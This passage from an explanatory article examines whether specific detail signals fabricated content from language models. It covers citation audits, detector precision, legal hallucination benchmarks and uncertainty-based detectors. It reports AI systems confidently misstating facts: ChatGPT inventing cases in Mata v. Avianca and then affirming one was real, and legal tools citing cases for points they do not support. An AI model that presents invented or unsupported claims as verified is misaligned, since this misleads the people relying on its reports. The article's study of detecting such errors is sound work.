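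Other methods give very different rates. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarise an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which identified 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000 (0.004%). Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated a rate about 65 times as high for the same archive. Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* audit includes 2023, when invented references were rarer. The audit also required evidence against each reference, and it checked only those with a DOI or a PubMed number, so its total excludes invented references without one.

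Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the author pattern better than Naser did, because they identified unmatched references by title alone. The invented references on arXiv credited smaller teams, consistent with Naser's result, and the names were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher's profile. But the names that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable real references, so a famous name is no reason to trust a reference.

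Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, similarly described invented references with the names of real, well-known researchers, plausible dates and titles that suited the citing paper, in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview in Chinese with the journalist Lin Zichen (2026). In one article in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented. Topaz also said that false alarms were the team's biggest technical problem, since even a very low rate produces a huge number among so many references.

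### What a low base rate does to a detector

Suppose a detector catches 80% of invented references and wrongly flags 20% of real ones. Naser's classifier, with its AUROC of 0.876, could probably do about this well on the data it was built for. In 100,000 references from arXiv, about 390 would be invented at the 0.39% rate. The detector would catch 312 of them, but it would also flag 19,922 real references. The share of its flags that are correct, called its precision, is

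$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.0039}{0.80 \times 0.0039 + 0.20 \times 0.9961} \approx 1.5\%.$$

A person would have to check about 65 of the references the detector flagged to find one that was invented. The detector would look much better on references straight from a chatbot.

| Source of the references | Base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv, 2025 | 0.21% | 0.8% |
| arXiv, 2025 | 0.39% | 1.5% |
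| SSRN, 2025 | 1.91% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 55% | 83% |

The detector has a likelihood ratio of 4 in every row, and only the base rate changes. For half of its flags on arXiv to be correct, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 0.3% while still catching 80% of the invented references. This calculation probably overstates the detector's performance, because authors are more likely to notice and remove the crudest inventions, and those that remain in a published paper may be harder to tell from real references.

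Looking references up in a database should work better than judging them by their text, but current tools also produce many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand, then tested five of these tools on them. Of the references, 33 had a serious problem, such as a wrong title or a broken DOI, and 71 were sound.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio |
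|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |

On this small test, Hallucinator had the highest likelihood ratio. About half of its flags were correct, but only because nearly a third of the references had problems. If it performed equally well at arXiv's rate of invented references, less than 1% of its flags would be correct. The tools often misread references in PDF files or failed to find real works that were missing from their databases. HalRef's result may be especially unrepresentative because its designers built it for papers in one conference format.

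Small tests can hide this problem if they report only how many fakes a method catches. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) took 100 references from student dissertations and altered the set so that 10 cited works that don't exist and 10 had corrupted details. They then asked two chatbots to look the references up. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 non-existent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. The result is promising for lookups, but Ali and Elawady don't report how many of the 80 unaltered references were wrongly flagged, so readers can't work out what share of flags would be correct in an ordinary dissertation.

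### An audit that went from 17.0% to 0.14%

One audit shows how easily real references can be mistaken for invented ones. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. İlter re-examined the data after a reader's question and withdrew that figure. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports a rate of 0.14%, or 13 invented references among the 9,012 that could be checked (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

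The original program read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. If a DOI ran into the text after it, the program treated the whole string as one DOI, found that it did not work and recorded it as a hallucinated identifier. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references. An automated search confirmed that 652 of the 939 supposed phantoms were real works, and another 208 matched no reference in the papers. İlter examined the rest and found no invented references among them either.

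The program had also failed to extract any references from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 invented references. For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand, with help from an AI assistant. No second person checked the verdicts independently, so the new figure could still be somewhat off. Counting all four unresolved references as invented would raise it only to 0.19%.

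Even the improved automated search had low precision. Its first pass flagged 49 candidates, of which only five (about 10%) were invented, and it missed the other eight of the 13 invented references. Its likelihood ratio was still close to 80, far higher than for any of the textual signs described above, because it wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of the other references.

The missed inventions had titles so close to real ones that the differences could pass as minor discrepancies. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications. One cited "ContrastiveMix", a real paper by Do, Lee and Hwang, but attributed it to Lin, Chen and Liu and changed its subject from information retrieval to spoken language. Others had DOIs with the correct prefix for the publisher. Two had the correct arXiv identifiers of the papers they distorted, so looking up the identifiers would have seemed to confirm them.

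Comparing authors did not reliably identify invented references. İlter searched again for 326 doubtful references and flagged 67 whose titles resembled a real work by different authors. Only four of the 67 were invented. Some of the others were real works that the databases didn't list or whose entries were damaged. Five of the nine recombined references were not flagged because their titles had changed too much for the search to find the original paper.

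## What do invented court cases show about detail as a warning sign?

Invented court cases show that a false citation can have every detail of a real one. They don't show that detailed legal writing is less reliable, because nearly every brief, good or bad, is full of citations. In tests where researchers knew the right answers, error rates varied widely among questions that asked for the same kind of detail. Many legal errors involve real cases that don't support the claim, so checking that the case exists won't catch them.

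### What a case citation contains

US lawyers identify a court decision by a short citation. A well-known invented example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation begins with the names of the two parties. "925 F.3d 1339" means that the decision starts on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which publishes federal appeals court rulings. The parentheses contain the year and the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. A lawyer who quotes the decision adds the page number of the quotation.

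A language model can complete this pattern without having learned any particular case. Legal text contains so many citations that a model can learn which reporter goes with which court, and roughly which volumes go with which years. A surname and an airline make a plausible pair of parties. But the model can't infer from these patterns whether a case with those parties starts on the cited page. That fact is arbitrary, like a person's birthday, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess.

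### Mata v. Avianca

*Varghese* comes from a lawsuit by Roberto Mata, who said a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight to New York. The airline argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without looking at any of the cases it cited. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find most of them. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith.

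Schwartz said the cases had seemed genuine because they had "various indicia of reliability", such as detailed facts and the names of judges from the right places. The visible problems were contradictions. The *Varghese* opinion, whose legal analysis Castel called "gibberish", begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight.

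The chat history also shows that ChatGPT produced the invented cases only after Schwartz asked for case law and "specific holdings". He had first asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. It also said that the time limit depends on the country where the lawsuit is filed, although Castel notes that courts have generally read the treaty as aiming for a uniform limit. Deleting the invented cases would have left the same unsupported argument.

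The citations were also consistent enough to pass a superficial check. For nine of the invented ones, Castel names or describes what really appears at that volume and page of the reporter. *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, for example, has the volume, page, court and year of a real case, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. The real and invented years match in all eight instances where Castel gives the real one, and the courts match in five of the nine. Someone who looked up only the volume and page would have found a real decision every time.

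### What a database of caught errors can show

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. People without a lawyer were responsible for 885 of the US cases, and lawyers were involved in 587. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a total of 2,203, probably for the same database, with 1,264 from 2026. Charlotin told Scientific American that the pace had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.

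The database separates invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed real cases. One filing can contain all three, as in *Mata*, whose entry lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misdescribed cases. Social Science Space ranked invented citations first among incidents up to mid-December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Some entries contain no invented cases. In November 2025, for example, Charlotin recorded a New York court's public censure of a lawyer over three misdescribed cases and a Vermont ruling about a single false quotation.

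This ranking probably overstates the share of invented cases. A search can show within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but finding a misdescription means reading the decision. Misdescriptions do reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* describes an October 2026 ruling on filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Penalties don't measure how unreliable a filing was either. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who had to pay the people who uncovered his false citations, after a judge had already ended the case over them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility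 for its errors.

The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many were sound or went unchallenged. In the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), people without a lawyer account for 64% of entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee similarly cautions that these figures don't establish which group makes more errors.

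The database also lacks the sound filings needed to test whether detail is a warning sign. Briefs written before ChatGPT existed suggest what such a comparison would find. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, which contained about four case citations each. This overstates the average, because they left out passages that cited no cases, but it shows how many citations ordinary legal writing can contain. A program that flagged every brief with many citations would flag most good briefs too, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

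### Tests of models on case law

In *Large Legal Fictions*, an early large test, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models more than 800,000 questions about real cases, so that they could check the answers against court records. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. These models are now old, but the pattern of their errors is still informative.

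Overall, the models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on those from district courts, the lowest level. The table shows GPT-4's error rates on five questions when the prompt included a few sample questions and answers.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
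| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Quote a passage from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |

The first row exaggerates the effect of obscurity. The question included the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court. That leaves one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the appeals courts and 94 for the district courts.

In the last two rows, GPT-4 did worst on Supreme Court cases, which is hard to explain by gaps in its knowledge. It probably declined to answer more often about obscure cases, and Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as not hallucinating. GPT-3.5's results support this. When asked to quote appeals and district court decisions, it had an error rate of 0% without sample answers in the prompt and 100% with them. The samples can't have erased thousands of correct quotations from the model. Dahl and colleagues describe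 refusals as generally rare, but on this question the samples seem to have led GPT-3.5 to invent quotations instead of refusing, so a quotation was not evidence that the model had memorized it.

Every model except Llama 2 also had a much lower error rate on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions, as measured by the network of citations between cases. The questions were the same for prominent and obscure cases, so the difference can't come from how much detail they asked for.

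Asking a model whether a case existed helped little. GPT-3.5 almost never denied that a real case existed, but Dahl and colleagues attribute such results partly to a tendency to answer "yes" about any case. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it said the case was.

Later tests show large differences between models. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model to draft the same 92 legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the volume and page. The rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

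Neither the number of citations nor the obscurity of the cases explains these differences. Newer models cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5, but a smaller share of their citations were false. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and its median case had more than 500 citations from other decisions. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. A reader who trusted famous cases more than obscure ones would have preferred GPT-3.5, the less reliable model. Still, if errors were independent, a document with 11 citations, about the average in this test, would have a 53% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-5.1's rate.

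Recalling the right case is harder for models than avoiding an invented one. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) asked 21 models to supply or complete citations from memory, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. Telling the models to admit uncertainty prevented some confident inventions but didn't increase the number of correct citations.

Models seem to find statutes easier to cite correctly than court cases, perhaps because a country has far fewer laws than court decisions. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked whether each section they cited from memory existed. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none, while one family of small Thai models invented between 2.0% and 23.8%. How far a reader could trust a law's name and section number therefore depended heavily on the model. Of the 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 named a law that doesn't exist, and the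 rest gave a real law a section it doesn't have.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

In *Mata*, Castel lists 12 faulty citations in the *Varghese* opinion. Six don't exist as given. The other six are real decisions that lack the quoted words or don't support the point. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, concerns penalties for a lawyer's misconduct and doesn't discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue. Someone who checked only whether the citations existed would have caught half of the 12.

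Searching a legal database before answering reduces invention but doesn't prevent this kind of error. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents and write an answer from them. They registered the questions before testing, so they couldn't select the ones that produced failures. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database, but one of the companies had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

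The links did lead to real documents. But in one answer, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. In another, it gave the correct case name, volume, page and year for *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about the online game Second Life, and took most of its wording from the decision. But it falsely presented those words as the court's view, when the court was describing an announcement by the defendant.

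Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI made errors in 17% of its answers. If those errors were independent and equally common per word, that rate would rise to about 26% at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' error rates. This estimate is rough because the word counts leave out refusals, while the error rates include them.

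Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that didn't support it. They counted a correct answer without citations only as incomplete. This scoring makes sense for lawyers, who need authorities they can use, but it means an answer with citations can count as hallucinated even when its legal claims are true. A higher hallucination rate among answers with citations would not, by itself, show that their legal claims were false more often.

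Models working from memory do much worse at describing real cases. Liu and colleagues rechecked 300 answers that Dahl and colleagues had collected from older models. Each question gave a case's citation and year and asked for its main holding (the legal point it decided). Only 42 answers were free of hallucination, though the sample may not be typical. Checking whether the cases existed would not have helped, because the questions supplied the citations. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark built on recent appeal decisions, also describes legal hallucination as often being a confident claim with a citation that doesn't support it.

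Automated checkers can find many of these errors, but they also raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error in the excerpts from old briefs, added the 300 holdings, and had GPT-5 check the citations with search tools. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall and 83.2% of the misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its $F_1$ score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0%. If both overall figures cover all 4,499 citations, only about 41% of its flags were correct, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The invented cases were also unusually easy to spot because Liu and colleagues gave them implausible volume or page numbers, unlike the ones in *Mata*.

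Sometimes a missing citation was the better warning. Magesh and colleagues found many answers in which Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. Readers saw the false rule without the citation that would have made it easiest to check.

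## Does detail matter more when other warning signs are present?

Obscure subjects, missing sources and a good measure of the model's own uncertainty are all much stronger warning signs than detail. Researchers have barely tested whether detail becomes more informative alongside one of these signs, that is, whether $d$ is above zero in the log-odds equation introduced earlier. In the closest experiment, GPT-4o wrote general and specialised reviews on three mental disorders, and the results conflict from one disorder to the next.

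### Why the same clue can look stronger

Suppose detail has a likelihood ratio of 2 whatever the other signs are, so that it always doubles the odds that a claim is false. If the probability was $p$ before the checker looked at detail, it rises by

$$\frac{2p}{1+p} - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{1+p}.$$

The size of this increase depends heavily on $p$.

| Probability before | Probability after | Increase in points |
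|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 |
| 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

As in the earlier example of standalone evidence, this can look like amplification even though $d$ is zero. Above about 41%, the increase in points shrinks again, so the same clue seems to matter less as the other signs get worse.

Log-odds are useful for judging whether two signs carry separate information, but the number of errors a check will find depends on probabilities. Checking 1,000 detailed claims instead of 1,000 average ones would turn up about 10 more errors at a base rate of 1%, and about 160 more at 30%. So a checker can have good reason to care more about detail on obscure subjects, where errors are more common, even if detail raises the log-odds of error no more there than elsewhere.

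### Obscure subjects

Claims about obscure subjects can be much more likely to be false. When Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT's biographies in 2023, factual precision fell from about 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. That is about a 21-fold rise in the odds that a claim was false. In biographies from the same collection, the odds of error were only about a tenth higher for numbers than for common nouns. The precision figures combine detailed and vague claims, so they don't show whether detail adds to the effect of obscurity. The model is also long out of date.

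Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, varied both the topic and how specific the request was. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on major depressive disorder (widely known and studied), binge eating disorder (less so) and body dysmorphic disorder (the least familiar). For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, with at least 20 references. They searched several databases for all 176 references, then checked the journals themselves for any they hadn't found.

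| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 3 of 33 (9.1%) | +6 | 3.4 |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (16.7%) | 11 of 24 (45.8%) | +29 | 4.2 |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32.3%) | 4 of 17 (23.5%) | −9 | 0.65 |

The odds ratio compares the specialised review with the general one. For binge eating, it is 11/13 divided by 6/30, or 4.2. In the first two rows, the specialised request raised the fabrication rate by almost five times as many percentage points for binge eating as for depression, but the odds ratios are nearly the same. If obscurity amplified the effect of a specialised request, the odds ratio should be highest for body dysmorphic disorder, but it is below 1.

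These numbers are too small to show whether the ratio differs between the three disorders. The 95% confidence intervals for the ratio are 0.3 to 34 for depression, 1.3 to 14 for binge eating and 0.2 to 2.5 for body dysmorphic disorder. If the true ratio were the same for all three, chance would produce differences this large about one time in nine. Linardon and colleagues did not model the interaction because some of the groups were too small.

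Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats every reference as independent when each group comes from a single review. The general review of body dysmorphic disorder may have been a bad one by chance, since only 3 of its 21 real references were free of errors, compared with 7 of 13 in the specialised review. Repeating each request 20 times would show whether the reversal is related to the disorder.

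The experiment also varied the request rather than the amount of detail in the answer. The specialised reviews covered a smaller literature, so a specialised request was partly a request about a more obscure subject. There were more than 100 clinical trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. An earlier test of Google's Bard, which Linardon and colleagues summarise, had the opposite result. None of Bard's 10 citations on a broad topic was accurate, while all five on a narrow topic led to real papers but named the wrong authors.

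In a rough check of the published counts, reviews with more references per hundred words tended to have a smaller share of invented ones (rank correlation −0.66 across six reviews). GPT-4o's specialised review of depression had 2.9 references per hundred words, of which 9% were invented, while its specialised review of binge eating had 2.2, of which 46% were invented. With only six reviews this could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that a model supplies less detail where it has less information. On digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder, GPT-4o gave only 17 references, although the prompt asked for at least 20.

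Including a DOI did not distinguish invented references from real ones either. GPT-4o gave one for 33 of the 35 invented references (94%) and 135 of the 141 real ones (96%), a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. Of the 33 DOIs on invented references, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles. The disorder a reference covered was a far better guide to whether it was invented. GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on depression and 29% of those on the other two disorders, an odds ratio of 6.4. Across all three disorders, the odds ratio for specialised reviews compared with general ones was 1.6.

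Testing properly for amplification would take a much larger study. Suppose that 2% of claims about familiar subjects are false, whether detailed or vague, while on obscure subjects 20% of vague claims and 33% of detailed ones are false. Detail then doubles the odds that a claim is false on obscure subjects but doesn't change them on familiar ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study would need about 7,400 independent claims, split equally among the four groups (familiar or obscure, vague or detailed).

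Models sometimes invent less about a subject when they know less about it. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about little-known artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations, then used the same question templates for artworks and papers that did not exist. The models tended to give false answers about the little-known items but were more likely to decline when the item was fictitious. Because the templates asked for the same kinds of detail in both cases, the difference must come from what the models knew. Fan and colleagues suggest that little-known items leave enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess, while fictitious ones leave none.

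If that is right, a specific answer is most doubtful when the model recognizes the subject but has learned little about it. Someone checking answers would miss this if they measured obscurity by a count such as the number of search results, because a fictitious subject would then look riskiest.

### Answers without a retrieved source

The main part of Fan and colleagues' benchmark compares answers from memory with answers based on web search. It contains 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding. Another AI model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The prompts tell the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims. An AI judge opens the cited sources, including PDF files, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For coding, the judge instead counts answers that rely on software packages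 or functions that don't exist.

The table shows the share of claims (for coding, answers) that the judge counted as hallucinated. GPT-5.2 ran in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, memory | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, memory | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
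| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on coding, but these increases were small enough to be chance. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

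The rates are high partly because the questions are hard and partly because a true claim with the wrong source counts as hallucinated, as it did in Magesh and colleagues' test of legal tools. On easier questions, a model may hardly need a source. Fan and colleagues note that even without search, models in the GPT-5 family hallucinated only about 1% of the time on LongFact, a set of prompts about well-documented topics. Vague answers may have helped keep that rate low, since Obeso and colleagues found that LongFact prompts often produce "vague and generic information" and wrote a larger set of their own partly for that reason.

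Every claim the judge checked came with a citation, so the benchmark has no group of claims without specific details and cannot show whether detail matters more when a model answers from memory. A comparison in percentage points could easily mislead. If detail doubled the odds of hallucination both with and without search, it would add 7 points to Opus 4.5's 84.0% rate on research questions from memory, but 16 points to its 29.6% rate with search. Detail would seem to matter less when the model answers from memory, although its effect on the odds was the same.

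The research questions do allow a comparison between citations that are themselves wrong and citations to sources that don't support what the model attributes to them.

| Model | Wrong citation: memory → search | Unsupported content: memory → search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

With search, GPT-5.2's rates of wrong citations and unsupported content both fell by about 22 points, but the odds of a wrong citation fell by a factor of 5.7 and the odds of unsupported content by a factor of only 2.6. For Opus 4.5, the odds fell by a factor of about 8 for wrong citations and about 12 for unsupported content. The lack of a source therefore doesn't make citations consistently more or less suspect than the claims attached to them.

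When a model can search, a reader clearly learns less from finding that a cited source exists. With search, 93% of Opus 4.5's citations were correct, but nearly 30% of its claims still lacked support in the source. Fan and colleagues think this happens partly because papers are often PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that cannot open a paper can still copy the correct title and author list from a search result, then guess what the paper found.

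The benchmark also provides some evidence that citing more sources from memory does not necessarily go with a higher error rate. On the legal questions, Fan and colleagues varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at the lowest setting and 1,073 at the highest, but its hallucination rate stayed close to 45%. GPT-5.2 cited 647 sources with no reasoning and 920 at the highest setting, while its rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%.

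Fan and colleagues suggest that models which reason more write more detailed answers, which raises the risk of hallucination. Their figures show this only between GPT-5.2's low and medium reasoning settings, where its sources rose from 798 to 882 and its hallucination rate from 28.8% to 33.5%. Over the full range of settings, more sources did not go with a higher rate in either model. However, reasoning may itself prevent errors, which could hide a harmful effect of the extra detail.

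### The model's own uncertainty

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, so a low-probability token could be a guess. Yeh and colleagues tested five scores based on this idea on the biographies in HalluEntity, where about 15% of the units are false. The likelihood ratios below follow from each score's precision at the threshold that best balanced errors caught against false alarms.

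| Score | What it adds to token probability | AUROC | False units caught | Share of flags correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Nothing | 0.57 | 74% | 18% | 1.2 |
| Entropy | How widely the probability is spread over possible tokens | 0.57 | 86% | 17% | 1.2 |
| CCP | Whether the alternatives would change the meaning | 0.57 | 100% | 15% | 1.0 |
| SAR | How much the sentence changes without the token | 0.67 | 51% | 26% | 2.0 |
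| Focus | Keywords, word frequency and earlier doubtful words | 0.78 | 66% | 38% | 3.5 |

Token probability alone barely beat guessing, partly because models were least certain about the first words of a sentence and more certain towards the end, where false words were most common.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the probabilities in the table come from Llama 3 8B, which processed the text afterwards. The scores are therefore based on the probability Llama assigned to ChatGPT's words, and don't measure ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with 16 other models and found that the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model.

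Focus comes from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, who designed it to imitate how people check facts. It is relevant here because it explicitly combines detail with uncertainty. In the version that Yeh and colleagues tested, the score for token $x_i$ is

$$y_i = \mathbf{1}[x_i \in K]\,(h_i + 0.9\,r_i), \qquad h_i = -\log \hat{p}(x_i) + 2^{H_i}.$$

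The first factor is 1 if the token belongs to a keyword and 0 otherwise. A language program picks the keywords, mainly names, numbers and nouns. $\hat{p}(x_i)$ is the token's probability, adjusted so that a word doesn't look suspicious merely because it is rare. $H_i$ is the entropy in bits, so $2^{H_i}$ is roughly the number of equally likely alternatives. The last term, $r_i$, is the average score of the earlier tokens, weighted by how strongly the model's attention links them to this one. Doubt about one word therefore carries over to later words that depend on it.

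Suppose a biography says an actor was born in Pensacola. If "Pensacola" has an adjusted probability of 5% and there are effectively eight alternatives, $h_i$ is 3 + 8 = 11. If the weighted average of the earlier scores is 4, the total is 11 + 0.9 × 4 = 14.6. The word "in" scores 0 regardless of the model's uncertainty.

The formula treats keywords as amplifying uncertainty, because uncertainty counts only when the token is a keyword. But keywords also raise the score on their own. Since $2^{H_i}$ is never below 1, every keyword token scores at least 1 and every other token scores 0, so a name the model is certain about still ranks above a verb it is unsure about. A high AUROC for the whole formula can't show which of the two effects is real.

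The gain from 0.57 to 0.78 can't all come from the keyword filter, because Focus also adds entropy, the adjustment for rare words and the carry-over from earlier tokens. Yeh and colleagues compared complete methods, so they don't report how much each part contributed. We can estimate what a filter would do alone from the error rates by word class. If about 22% of all words are false, nouns, names and numbers account for roughly 59% of the false words and 35% of the true ones. A rule that scored these words 1 and everything else 0 would have an AUROC of

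$$0.5 + \frac{0.59 - 0.35}{2} = 0.62.$$

This is only approximate, because it counts words while Yeh and colleagues scored units. But it suggests that knowing a word's class is at least as useful as knowing its probability, and that most of Focus's advantage comes from elsewhere. The filter also adds little in practice, because it mainly excludes words like "in", which no checker would look up anyway.

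Focus raised many false alarms among the keywords themselves. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it flagged "American" and the film *A Bronx Tale*, both of which were correct. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues explain in *Hallu Entity* (2025), the published version of their paper, that a correct name can have a low probability when the text could correctly continue in several ways. A list of Hicks's films could begin with any of them, so each title is individually unlikely. A low probability for a name can therefore mean that the model doesn't know the answer, or that the question has several correct answers.

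Obeso and colleagues better show how well uncertainty detects fabricated details, because they used each model's own probabilities and scored only names, dates, citations and similar items. They compared their probes, which read the model's internal activations, with three measures of uncertainty. For one of these, semantic entropy, they cut long answers off just before a detail, had the model continue each one 10 times and measured how much the meaning varied. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

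| Method | Long answers | Medical answers | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (based on the token's probability) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Best probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

All the items in the first two columns are specific, so a rule based on the presence of detail would score 0.5. The other signals still separated many true details from false ones, and the probes were much better at this than the model's probabilities. The trivia results are probably inflated, because that test kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or never.

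In the log-odds equation, the effect of uncertainty is $c + d$ for a detailed claim and $c$ for a vague one. Obeso and colleagues' data contain no vague claims, so they provide evidence only about $c + d$. Adding vague claims such as "she had a successful career" would not be simple, because they have no obvious token to score. Their wording can also vary widely without changing the meaning, so a low probability would be even harder to interpret.

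Their data do allow a narrower test of whether an internal warning sign works better for some kinds of detail than others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes performed about equally well on every type of name, date and number with at least 200 examples. This gives no reason to trust a warning about a date more than one about a person's name.

Asking the model directly is a weaker way to measure its uncertainty. When Obeso and colleagues showed models a sentence from their own answers and asked whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia questions but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Training the models for this task improved the results only slightly.

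When every answer is specific, using even a good internal signal to block wrong answers also blocks some correct ones. Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA questions whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 28% to 50%, but the model attempted only 19% of the questions instead of 76%. It gave about 83% fewer wrong answers and 55% fewer correct ones.

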